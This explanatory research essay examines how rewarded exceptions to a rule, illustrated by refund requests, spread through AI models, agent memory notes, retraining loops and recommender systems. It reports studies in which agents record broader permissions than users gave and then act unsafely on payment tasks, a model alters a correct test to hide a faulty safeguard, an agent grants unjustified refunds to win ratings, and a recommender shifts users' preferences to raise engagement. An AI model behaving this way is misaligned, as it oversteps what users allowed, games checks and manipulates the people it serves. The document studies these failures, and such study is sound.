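Counting exceptions leaves out how a network stores them. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) worked this out for a simplified network that learns a ranking with one exception. In a league of nine teams, for example, the network learns that team 1 beats team 2, team 2 beats team 3, and so on down to team 9, but also that team 6 beats team 4. Teams 4, 5 and 6 then form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. A good learner would remember the loop and still infer that team 3 beats team 7, a match it has never seen.

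The network gives each team j a rank r_j. For a match it has not seen, its output is r_j − r_k, and a positive number means that j wins. For a match from its training, the output is

m · y + (1 − m)(r_j − r_k), with m = α/(α + λ),

where y is the correct answer (1 or −1) and m is the weight on memory. λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, which developers commonly use to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. α describes how the network represents a match. At 0 it represents the two teams separately, and at 1 it represents each pairing as a unit of its own.

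If α is 0, the network relies entirely on ranks and can't store the loop, because no ranking puts 4 above 5, 5 above 6 and 6 above 4. If α is 1, it is a lookup table that stores every match in its training and can't predict any other. At values in between, it can store the loop and still predict matches it wasn't trained on, but the exception distorts the ranks. They tend to rise through the loop when they should fall, which lowers the teams above it and raises the teams below it. If α is too large or the penalty too strong, the network predicts that team 7 beats team 3, though it still ranks teams 1 to 3 and teams 7 to 9 correctly within each group.

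One exception can be harmless or can reverse the answer to a case it doesn't cover, depending on the network. Adding more teams that follow the ranking made the inference across the loop harder, and hurt it more than lengthening the loop did. By Yang's formula, the extra teams should have made the one exception easier to tolerate.

Cheng and Lippl tested the theory by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 language models on sports results and poker hands. The models generally ordered items correctly on either side of the loop. They were much less reliable at remembering the loop and making inferences across it, and some were wrong more often than chance. When the researchers trained only the last layer and penalised changes to its weights, a strong enough penalty made the models systematically wrong about matches like 3 against 7.

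If refunds work similarly, customers whose cases are most like the exception are most at risk of a wrong answer. Keeping a model close to its starting point might not protect them. But the result may not carry over to RLHF, where the penalty usually applies to changes in a model's answers, not its weights.

### No safe quota for refunds

The formula applies to kinds of request, not individual requests, so a shop that expects 10,000 late requests can't use it to conclude that rewarding 1,086 exceptions is safe. Unlike words, excuses don't come already divided into kinds, so the shop can divide them however it likes. Suppose it lists 20 reasons for being late, of which six justify a refund. The limit is 6.7, so the rule is safe. If the shop then splits one of those six, "in hospital", into surgery, childbirth and accidents, it has 22 reasons and eight exceptions, and the limit is 7.1. The rule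 now fails, though the customers and their refunds are the same.

It is also unclear which cases to include in N. If only refunds with five stars count, every kind of case is an exception, and the rule fails as soon as there are three kinds. If everything the model saw in its original training counts, the limit on exceptions is too high to matter. Yang's theory doesn't settle which cases to count, because it describes a child who has no rule yet, whereas a deployed assistant starts with one and may have it in its prompt.

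That head start could help. When Cheng and Lippl taught language models a ranking without exceptions, the models generalised better if it matched the real strength of poker hands than if it reversed it. An assistant that already expects shops to enforce deadlines may similarly hold on to the rule longer than a model trained from scratch. Even so, the gradual decline in Friedman and colleagues' models suggests that there may be no number of exceptions below which the rule is untouched. (An abrupt change is still possible in agents that learn from their own history, where each answer influences the next.)

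The number of different reasons for refunds may matter more than the number of refunds, as it did in the two-weight assistant. The adults' slight preference for the ending they had seen with a larger number of rare nouns also suggests this. A thousand refunds for one reason might therefore weaken the rule less than a hundred refunds spread across twenty reasons, but none of these studies tested this on a deployed model.

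The effect may also depend on whether the exceptions have something in common. German has five plural endings, and none covers more than 38% of the nouns that children hear most often, so none can be the general rule. Yang argues that children instead divide the nouns by gender and final sound, and find a workable rule within each group. Hospital refunds could similarly become a separate, narrow rule and leave the deadline intact for everyone else. Refunds that staff approved for twenty unrelated reasons would be harder to group, unless the assistant recognised that none of the customers could have returned the goods in time.

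## What happens when exceptions are rewarded round after round?

A deployed assistant encounters exceptions one after another. It answers some requests, learns from the reactions and applies what it learned to the next requests, so an early mistake can affect what it learns later. Two experiments tracked this loop over repeated rounds, one using agents with fixed weights that kept their history in the prompt, and the other using small models that trained every night, some for a year. Neither experiment rewarded justified exceptions to a written rule, though the first came fairly close. Agents that write notes for themselves after a user waives a rule for one job provide more direct evidence.

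### Easy problems before hard ones

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents mathematics problems to solve either by writing and running Python code or by reasoning without it. (This is a different Han from the one who led Meta's study of hearts.) Agents lost 0.7 points for using code and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The easy problems were simple enough to solve without code, so the net score was 0.5 points with code and 1.0 without it. On a hard problem, using code raises the expected score if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

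In the terms of the refund example, using the tool is the general habit, and skipping it on an easy problem is a justified exception. A hard problem is the near-miss case.

The researchers used three versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. They gave one no further training after its developer released it. They trained another with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and the third with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. The GRPO reward included a bonus for using the tool, however hard the problem was. A fourth agent was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

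Each agent solved between zero and five easy problems and then faced a hard one. After each problem, it saw its reward and summarised its experience, and the summary was included in its next prompt. The weights did not change during these rounds. The table shows how often each agent used the tool on the 157 hard problems and how many of them it solved.

| Easy problems first | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Accuracy, 0 → 5 |
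|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-trained | 57% | 41% | 32% | 27% | 22% | 17% | 59% → 45% |
| DPO-trained | 59% | 59% | 45% | 37% | 38% | 29% | 62% → 49% |
| Untrained | 45% | 53% | 38% | 32% | 27% | 25% | 55% → 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 48% | 45% | 46% | 50% | 47% | 32% → 25% |

The exception spread to hard problems in all four agents, most of all in the GRPO-trained one, where tool use fell from 57.3% to 17.2%. Stating in the prompt that the tool was preferable for complex problems did not prevent this.

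The loss of accuracy is less certain. After five easy problems, the GRPO-trained agent solved 22 fewer hard ones (45.2%, down from 59.2%), a drop that is probably too large to be chance. The untrained agent solved only seven fewer, even though its tool use almost halved. Han and colleagues conclude that the trained agents ended up worse than the untrained one, but the gaps were only eight problems for GRPO and two for DPO. They report no run where the history was equally long but skipping the tool earned no extra reward, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the longer prompts.

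The incentives are also puzzling, because an example prompt in the paper's appendix offers 1.2 points, not 5, for what is clearly an olympiad problem. With that reward, using the tool would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by at least 42 percentage points, so skipping it might often be sensible. But the incentives did not change from round to round, so they cannot explain why the agents skipped the tool more often as their history grew.

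### A slide or a tipping point?

The GRPO-trained agent's tool use fell quickly at first and then more slowly. It dropped by 16 points after the first easy problem, by 9 after the second, and by about 5 in each later round. This is the opposite of what the word "tipping" suggests, which is a policy that holds for a while and then gives way. Han and colleagues place the steepest drop between the second and third rounds, but in their own figures the largest drop comes earlier for every agent.

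A sudden drop would not have been conclusive either, because ordinary learning can produce one. Suppose the two-weight refund assistant learns in rounds, each with the same number of hospital requests, and the shop rewards the assistant only for those it grants. If p is the chance of granting a hospital request, the number of rewards is proportional to p, and each reward raises both weights in proportion to 1 − p. Both weights therefore rise by k · p(1 − p) per round. With k set to 0.26, learning the exception takes 100 rounds.

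| Round | Hospital refunds granted | No-reason refunds granted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 8% | 6% |
| 40 | 24% | 11% |
| 60 | 76% | 29% |
| 80 | 92% | 42% |
| 100 | 95% | 50% |

Hospital refunds rise sharply around round 50, but no particular event causes this. The assistant learns slowly at first because it rarely grants a refund that could earn a reward, and slowly at the end because it has little left to learn. Refunds to customers with no reason rise more evenly and are still rising after hospital refunds level off.

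Better evidence of tipping would be a change that sustains itself, or similar starting points that lead to opposite results. Han and colleagues found something like this in a game played by eight copies of a larger model, Qwen3-8B. In each of three rounds, every agent chose whether to join a scheme. If enough agents joined, everyone's capital grew by 20%. If too few joined, the joiners lost 20% and the others lost nothing. The agents could see each other's choices from earlier rounds.

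The researchers called joining "collusion" and trained some agents to avoid it. When success required four agents, the training initially cut the share who joined from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. But joining became more common over the rounds when success required only two or four agents. When it required six or eight, early failures reduced joining, often almost to zero. In one game between GRPO-trained agents, five joined in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

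That is tipping in the ordinary sense, although the threshold came from the game's rules, not from the models. The choice was also harmless, since the printed prompt describes it as investing in a shared pool and mentions no victim. Training did not always wear off, either. In a six-round bargaining game, DPO-trained agents kept to their assigned roles throughout, while untrained agents strayed more and more. The collusion result matters most to a shop that runs several assistants on one shared record, because a refund that earned one assistant five stars becomes a precedent for the others.

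In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a situation closer to the refund example. A customer-service agent worked through 100 rounds, storing each case with its rating and retrieving relevant cases later. Every ten rounds, they ran the same kind of safety check on it, using ten test queries. The agent was stable until round 60 and then abruptly became unsafe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund some time after round 50 and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

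One rewarded refund seems to have changed how the agent treated everyone. But that refund was never justified, and the finding comes from only one simulated history and ten queries. Deleting the record of that refund and repeating the test would have tested the cause better than reading the logs.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%. Rath simulated both the workflows and their outcomes and measured no running agents, so these figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how soon or how much real agents drift.

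### A year of nightly training

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) changed the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough for a phone. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the rest fixed. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop where it had to find and buy a product that matched a request. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Each morning it was tested on the same 50 tasks and scored from 0 to 100. The study included 127 runs across WebShop and a customer-service benchmark.

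The judge differed between conditions. When the judge knew the true outcome, the models' scores rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own attempts averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. Those that could also take the user's words into account fell from 45 to 23. A model that never learned scored 14.

Five models of the kind that heard the user continued for a year, and none recovered. They peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three at zero. A single run judged by the true outcome scored 61 on the last day.

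One possible explanation was that each night's training overwrote what the adapter had learned before. Kongsilp therefore compared four designs. The first kept training the same adapter, and the second did so with a learning rate that halved every four days. The third froze the adapter every two days and added a new one, and the fourth did the same but made each new adapter smaller than the last. All four averaged between 46 and 53 on day 7 and between 26 and 38 on day 14, so protecting old learning was evidently not enough to prevent the decline. The comparison with the true-outcome runs is imperfect, however, because only in the runs with other judges did the model get a second try at failed tasks and extra training from it.

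These scores mostly measure whether the model finishes a purchase before running out of steps. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of test tasks and ran out of steps in the rest. After two weeks of training in which its attempts were judged by their true outcome, it bought something in 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. A "collapsed" run had almost stopped completing purchases, buying something in about 4% of tasks.

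This helps explain the collapse and also makes it harder to escape. A model that no longer buys anything produces no successful purchases for the judge to pick. One collapsed run stayed at zero for 60 days while it kept replaying its bad lessons. That run is a better example of a self-sustaining change than the fall in tool use. A refund assistant could get stuck in a similar way. Once it grants every late request, it produces no correct refusals, so rating its own answers cannot teach it to refuse again.

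### Polite failures

How a run collapsed depended a good deal on how polite the simulated users were. Kongsilp built a separate scoring model to judge from users' reactions which attempts had succeeded. It had no access to the attempts themselves, and nightly training never changed it. In one experiment, the simulated users behaved more like people, and some gave up politely. One asked for loafers in size 6.5 for under 60 dollars, and the shopping model bought nothing. The user replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The scoring model gave this the top score with 92% confidence, so the failed attempt became a training example.

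Three of the five runs learned from one to three such farewells on their first night. By the next day they scored between 0 and 3, and they never recovered. The other two ended at 55 and 57.

Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that ranking the runs by share of failures exactly reverses their ranking by score. Kongsilp points out that this correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model can supply only failed attempts as lessons. It weakens to −0.61 when the runs that used the true outcome as judge are left out.

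The first night is a fairer test, since every model starts it with about the same skill. Of 20 runs that used the reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and that run had never learned anything.

An improved reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. This test was not blind, because the reader's instructions included an example almost identical to the loafers farewell. Four of five runs with this reader scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but the fifth collapsed after a single give-up.

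Then the four good runs faded too, from between 36 and 44 on day 30 to between 9 and 22 on day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. Being careful had left them with only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for runs judged by the true outcome. This scarcity may not fully explain the fading, because some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer lessons. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day, which would show whether scarcity alone causes the fading.

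A shop that trains its model only on a few carefully checked refunds might see the same slow decline, though a much larger model could behave differently. Reading customers' reactions more carefully would not catch an unjustified refund, because the customer who got one is delighted and will say so clearly.

The customer-service runs support this. In these runs, an agent changed bookings and orders in a database that the simulated customer could not see. The reader interpreted the customers correctly, and most of the thanks it accepted were sincere, but the agent had failed in 80% of the conversations the reader chose as lessons. The larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion weights, solved 23% of test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days.

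In that experiment, even training only on conversations that had truly succeeded lowered the same model's score from 23% to 13%. Almost three quarters of those conversations were about airlines, where the model succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telephone support, which those conversations didn't cover, fell from 32% to 10%. With three runs and small tests, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a stream of correct exceptions could crowd out a model's other behaviour simply by making up most of its training data.

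Users' reactions can also make good work look bad. *CARE* (2026), which covers customer-service agents in commercial use, describes a frustrated customer who wanted a refund for an order cancelled because the courier was late. The agent never gave the status of the refund, and an initial review marked the conversation as a failure. A second review found that the agent had behaved as expected, because its rules required the customer to pick the right order first. Training on the first review would have discouraged the agent from making that required check.

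At the refund desk, customers' politeness could even make the policy stricter. A hospital patient who is wrongly refused and writes "thanks anyway" signs off much like the shopper who wanted loafers. If the training system counts that reply as a success, the assistant learns to refuse patients.

### Exceptions kept as notes

Despite these failures, learning from feedback can still work. The agents in *Learning on the Job* had fixed weights and a store of written notes. They improved as they worked on 97 banking tasks, each of which came up four times. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

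| Model | No memory | Told only whether it succeeded | Also given the right answer after failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

After each successful attempt, the agent wrote a note with a rule in the form "WHEN this situation THEN this action". The WHEN part had to name what distinguished the situation from similar ones. After a failure, an agent that had not seen the right answer could record only what to avoid. Later notes could not weaken a verified rule or add an exception to it. If two similar situations called for different actions, the agent wrote one rule with a branch for each. For the refund desk, such a rule might be to grant the late refund if the customer was in hospital and refuse it if the customer gave no reason, which stores the near-miss case alongside the exception.

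The memory did little harm on tasks that Mistral Large could already solve. Of the 13 it solved without memory, it still solved ten with corrections, and chance could explain the loss of the other three. *Learning on the Job* acknowledges that a rule general enough to be useful can misfire in a situation that only looks similar. The feedback in this test was always correct, unlike customers' star ratings, and each condition ran only once.

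Without such discipline, agents tend to write notes that are too broad. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested this with granted exceptions. An agent doing a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, asked the user to confirm, and the user told it not to keep asking. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. Of 599 such notes from five Claude models, 93% recorded a broader permission than the user had given. One agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

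The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions involving tasks with far more at stake, such as changes to payments, where a quick check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With them, Sonnet did so 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. Permission given for coding chores carried over to everyday errands about as strongly as to other coding tasks.

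This is direct evidence that an exception can loosen a general policy, even without any rating. But the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out harm, so the rates do not show how often harm would occur in normal use.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways an exception can turn into a broader policy. The agent can write a note that covers more than the original permission, or it can apply a note, even a precise one, to cases the note doesn't cover. In the simplest version of the first error, the note keeps the action but drops the condition, so an agent that follows it exactly will be wrong whenever the condition isn't met. Suppose 1,000 customers request refunds late, and 900 of them have no good reason. An agent following the note "grant late refunds" will wrongly refund those 900, while an agent following "grant late refunds to hospital patients" will wrongly refund none.

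To isolate the second error, the researchers gave some agents the full transcript of the original conversation instead of the note. On tasks with a single action, agents with notes took 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions as agents with transcripts. But when agents had to work through a batch of already reviewed decisions that included one harmful item, transcripts were about as harmful as notes, so an agent can still learn the wrong lesson from a full transcript.

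Another of their experiments varied how many exceptions the agent had met. A programmer normally shouldn't edit a test just to make a program pass it, but may do so when the program is right and the test is out of date. The agents handled up to ten such cases, keeping a note as they went, and then met a case where the test was correct and had caught a faulty security check or other safeguard. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes altered the correct test so that it no longer caught the fault. It did this 3% of the time with no memory, 54% after one justified repair and 82% after ten, so most of the increase came with the first exception.

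### Memory and weights compared

Changes through either memory or weights can be sudden or gradual. Shao and colleagues contrast sudden changes through memory with gradual changes through weights. When they let two models train themselves on coding problems for 200 steps, safety on a test of harmful requests declined steadily, with no sudden change like the one at round 60. But in the other experiments, the mathematics agents changed step by step through their prompts, and the WebShop models collapsed abruptly through their weights.

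A single case's share of the system's recent experience may be a better predictor. A note that the agent reads before every conversation can take full effect immediately. On a first night with six lessons or fewer, one polite farewell could supply most of the training. In a loop like Cursor's, a single rating has very little effect. A single odd refund is therefore a greater risk for a small shop that fine-tunes its own assistant each night than for a large company, which has more to fear from a consistent bias.

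Storing an exception in memory has the clear advantage that it doesn't affect conversations where its note is absent. But many systems retrieve notes that resemble the current request, so they can apply an exception to the wrong cases, as also happens in training. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes an agent that was checking the statistics in a research paper and retrieved a record of an earlier success with the same paper. The earlier task was different, and the agent left out several checks that the new one needed. In the same way, a system could retrieve the note about the hospital refund for any late customer who had ordered the same shoes.

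Frequent rewriting can also make notes worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives an example from a simulated science laboratory, where an agent condensed its experience into advice to look for a heat source whenever a task involved changing a substance's state, even though some of those tasks were about freezing.

A shop can read its assistant's notes and delete the bad ones, whereas undoing a change in the weights usually means going back to an earlier checkpoint and losing whatever else the model has learned since. But reading a note may not show whether it is safe. Liang and colleagues found that how broadly a note was worded did not consistently predict how often an agent would act unsafely on it. The shop would have to test the assistant with the note loaded, much as it would test a new checkpoint.

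Telling the agent to be careful didn't solve the problem either. Shao and colleagues instructed it to treat memories as references and decide independently. In 40 test cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, this reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%. Without any memory, the rate had been zero.

Some systems store what they learn first in the prompt and then in the weights. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models play simple puzzle games and write notes on what they learned. The notes helped, but the gains levelled off as the notes filled the prompt. The researchers then trained each model to answer without the notes as it would have answered with them, by minimising the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. The improved model played the games again, wrote better notes and trained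 on those, and its success rate rose with each cycle.

Dong and colleagues also found that the model learned more from extracted notes than from raw records of play. This effect was useful here but caused the problem with the coding chores, because a short general note changes behaviour more than a full record does, whether or not the generalisation is sound. If a shop's assistant wrote "grant late refunds" and the shop then trained the model on such notes in the same way, the overbroad rule would enter the weights, and deleting the note would no longer remove the rule.

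## Do exceptions change what users ask for?

People learn from each other which requests succeed. After the shop's assistant refunds a hospital patient on day 33, a friend of the patient who is late returning a coat may mention a hospital appointment too, and someone on a bargain-hunting forum may recommend mentioning one. The assistant then receives more requests that mention hospitals and grants many of them, and the resulting five-star ratings help to train the next checkpoint. The two-weight assistant received the same mix of requests in every round, but in a real shop the assistant's earlier decisions can change the mix.

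Most research on such loops is theoretical and deals with lending or recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on platforms such as YouTube. The results apply to granted exceptions only by analogy.

### Models that change their own data

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a traffic app that can make its own prediction false, because so many drivers take the route it names as fastest that the route fills up. A prediction can also make itself true. If a bank expects a customer to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and ask what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data that the model has changed.

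Let θ be the model's weights and D(θ) the data that people produce while that model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is a number for how badly the model does on one piece of data, z. Each round of retraining picks the weights with the lowest average loss on the data from the round before:

θ_(t+1) = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_t).

The process settles if it reaches a model that is already the best one for the data it brings about. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, and they prove that retraining always reaches one, and only one, if

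ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far the data can move when the weights move by one unit. γ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, so a high γ keeps the model close to the best fit. β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the weights or the data move by one unit, so if β is high, a small shift in the data can change the model a lot.

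Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two possible models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, the distance shrinks each round, and all starting points lead to the same stable model. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. Retraining can also alternate between models when people's reactions contradict the predictions. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

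The proof needs a loss that is bowl-shaped as a function of the model's weights, and a neural network's loss is not. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. Even so, the condition is more useful for understanding a feedback loop than for certifying a deployed language model.

### A refund desk whose customers adapt

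Suppose that 2% of late requests would cite a hospital stay even if the shop never paid anyone. For each percentage point on last round's grant rate, another half a point of requests cite one. The share citing a hospital is then

s = 0.02 + 0.5 × (last round's grant rate),

and the assistant grants a share

g = 0.10 + k · s

of all late requests, where k is how strongly the grant rate responds to hospital requests. With k at 0.9, the assistant grants every request that cites a hospital and a tenth of the others, however common hospital requests become. A higher k means that it also becomes more generous to customers who never mention a hospital, which is spillover.

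| Round | Cite hospital, k = 1 | Granted, k = 1 | Cite hospital, k = 2 | Granted, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 12% | 2% | 14% |
| 2 | 8% | 18% | 9% | 28% |
| 3 | 11% | 21% | 16% | 42% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 22.5% | 23% | 56% |
| 6 | 13.6% | 23.6% | 37% | 84% |
| 8 | 13.9% | 23.9% | 51% | 100% |

When k is 1, the gap between the grant rate and 24% halves every round, so the rate settles at 24%. When k is 2, the rate rises 14 points a round until the assistant grants every request. By round 4, at least 43% of the customers who don't mention a hospital also get refunds.

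The example fits the general condition if training minimises ½(g − 0.10 − k · s)². Then ε is 0.5, γ is 1 and β is k (for any k of at least 1), so the condition ε < γ/β becomes 0.5 < 1/k, which means k must be below 2. The strength of the loop is the customers' response, 0.5, multiplied by the assistant's response, k. If customers responded a fifth as strongly, even the assistant with k at 2 would settle at 17.5%.

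Even if the grant rate settles, it may settle at a level the shop would never have chosen. With k at 1.5, it settles at 52%. With k above about 1.73, the formula settles at more than 100%, which in practice means that everyone gets a refund. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) cites work by Kabra and Patel in which retraining settled far from the best model, or never settled, under simple and realistic shifts.

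The refund bill can also rise without any change of policy. With k at 0.9, the assistant treats each kind of request as it did at the start, but the grant rate climbs from 12% to 21% because more customers cite a hospital. The mix of customers also changed in the original refund example, but here the assistant's own refunds caused the change.

Even without policy drift, the shop might be paying many people it didn't mean to pay. When the loop with k at 1 settles, 14% of late customers cite a hospital, and six in seven of them would not have done so at the start. Some of these additional customers may be real patients who hadn't known that asking could help, and for them the loop has made the exception fairer. Others may be exaggerating. An assistant that has learned the exception perfectly will pay them too, because their messages now mention a hospital, as only patients' messages once did.

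Perdomo and colleagues' lending simulation has the same difficulty. Applicants can change some of the things a bank looks at, such as how many credit lines they have open, but not others, such as their age. The changes improve their scores without affecting whether they will repay. In the simulation, ε is higher when changes are easier for applicants to make. Typing "I was in hospital" takes a customer almost no effort. If the shop asked for a discharge letter, fewer customers would adapt their story, but some real patients would also give up.

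*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses loops of the same form as the refund example. Part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, and the rest is the model's last prediction multiplied by a feedback strength, which is 0.5k in the refund example. Retraining settles if the feedback strength is between −1 and 1. When k is 2, the feedback strength is exactly 1 and no stable point exists.

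Hardt also shows that a penalty on large predictions can restore stability, however strong the feedback. If the penalty divides each new grant rate by 1.5, the loop with k at 2 settles at 28% instead of reaching 100%. But the penalty also cuts the first-round grant rate from 14% to about 9%, before any customer has adapted, and it applies equally to patients and everyone else.

Three consecutive rounds are enough to estimate the feedback strength. Grant rates of 12%, 18% and 21% rise by six points and then by three, a ratio of one half. If each later step is half the one before, the rate will level off at 24%. Rates of 14%, 28% and 42% rise by equal steps, so they show no sign of levelling off. A real shop's figures would be much noisier, and Hardt notes that the ratio is unreliable when the surroundings change for other reasons, such as during a flu season.

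### What recommenders learn from their own choices

A recommender scores each item by how it predicts a person will respond, shows the top few and learns from what the person does with them. People can't click on items they never see, so what the recommender shows now limits the data it can learn from later. Three simulation studies each isolate a different part of this feedback loop.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) separates the user's part in the feedback loop from the system's. In the paper's simulation, clicking on an item usually shifts the user's interest in it one way by a small fixed amount, and ignoring it shifts the interest back by the same amount. The paper proves that under mild conditions, interest in an item that keeps appearing eventually becomes extreme in one direction or the other. The recommender affects how soon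 this happens. Four of the five recommenders tested quickly narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with exposure, while the fifth, which picked items at random, did not.

A recommender that knew the user's exact interests narrowed faster than those that had to learn them. Trying out random items usually slowed the narrowing, but sometimes sped it up by revealing the items whose appeal grew fastest. Steadily adding new items was a more dependable remedy because no item then had to appear indefinitely. This remedy doesn't suit a refund desk, where new kinds of excuse put more pressure on the rule.

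*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes stayed fixed. It measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, compared with the overlap under ideal recommendations. After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When the system retrained in every round on all the data so far, the overlap kept growing, but users got no more value from their choices. The users who lost the most value tended to be those whose choices had converged the most.

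The record of people's choices had changed but their tastes had not, so a system that inferred their tastes from the record would have been wrong. A shop can make a similar mistake if it treats a rise in hospital requests as evidence that more of its customers are ill. Chaney and colleagues also warn that testing a new recommender on such records favours systems similar to the one that produced them. By the same reasoning, last month's refund requests would be a poor test of a stricter assistant, because many customers wrote them expecting a lenient one.

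A system might also gain by changing what people want. Williams and colleagues' chatbot found users who were already easy to exploit. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied recommenders that could make users easier to please. One maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. The table shows how much simulated users valued the chosen items, judged by three sets of preferences.

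| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create and worst when judged by users' initial preferences. The last column is a proxy for how people might have changed without a recommender steering them. Carroll and colleagues treat changes close to this, or to no change, as "safe shifts", and the penalty discourages others. The penalty reduced engagement by almost a third. They designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would increase engagement, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

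A refund assistant could do something similar within one conversation by asking, "Were you unwell at all during the 30 days?" Many customers could truthfully say yes, which would give the assistant a reason to pay, and high ratings would reinforce asking the question. Next time, those customers might mention an illness without being asked.

### Tests on real platforms

The field experiment closest to a granted exception was run on a Chinese short-video platform in the spring of 2022. The platform wanted people to sleep more, so it had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. It removed the bonus for each user once one reminder had appeared, so it departed from its usual ranking at most once per person, and for a good reason.

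*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the bonus with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the eligible users used the app 14.75% more at night, although only 18% of them saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the other group. Eight weeks after the bonus ended, their night use was still 3.6% higher. Their overall use rose by 2.2% and returned to normal after about six weeks.

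Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games also took up 3.9% more of their recommendations than in the comparison group, anime 2.5% more and books 2.4% less. Categories that celebrity fans had already been watching tended to gain the most. Luo and colleagues infer that people's reactions to the reminders gave the recommender information about their tastes that its usual choices would not have revealed.

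However, the researchers did not observe the recommender's updates, and celebrity videos gained only 0.6% over those eight weeks, much less than games. Users also watched a larger share of what the system recommended in almost every category, perhaps because the recommendations had improved or because people had got into the habit of staying up. Either way, random assignment makes it fairly clear that a small, well-meant departure from the usual ranking had effects far beyond the reminders.

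Audits with simulated accounts isolate the system's side of the loop, because the accounts' interests never change. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 such accounts for 10 to 16 days. A language model decided which videos each account would watch in full, like and bookmark, according to an assigned interest. The feeds shifted strongly towards cooking and US politics for accounts with those interests. TikTok limited this shift for topics prone to misinformation, such as vaccines and climate change.

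*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) followed chains of recommendations from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election, and found that relevance to the starting topic dropped immediately after the first step. User feedback therefore doesn't necessarily make a system give users more of the same. The audits can't show whether a deliberate limit on this feedback or some other part of the ranking is responsible.

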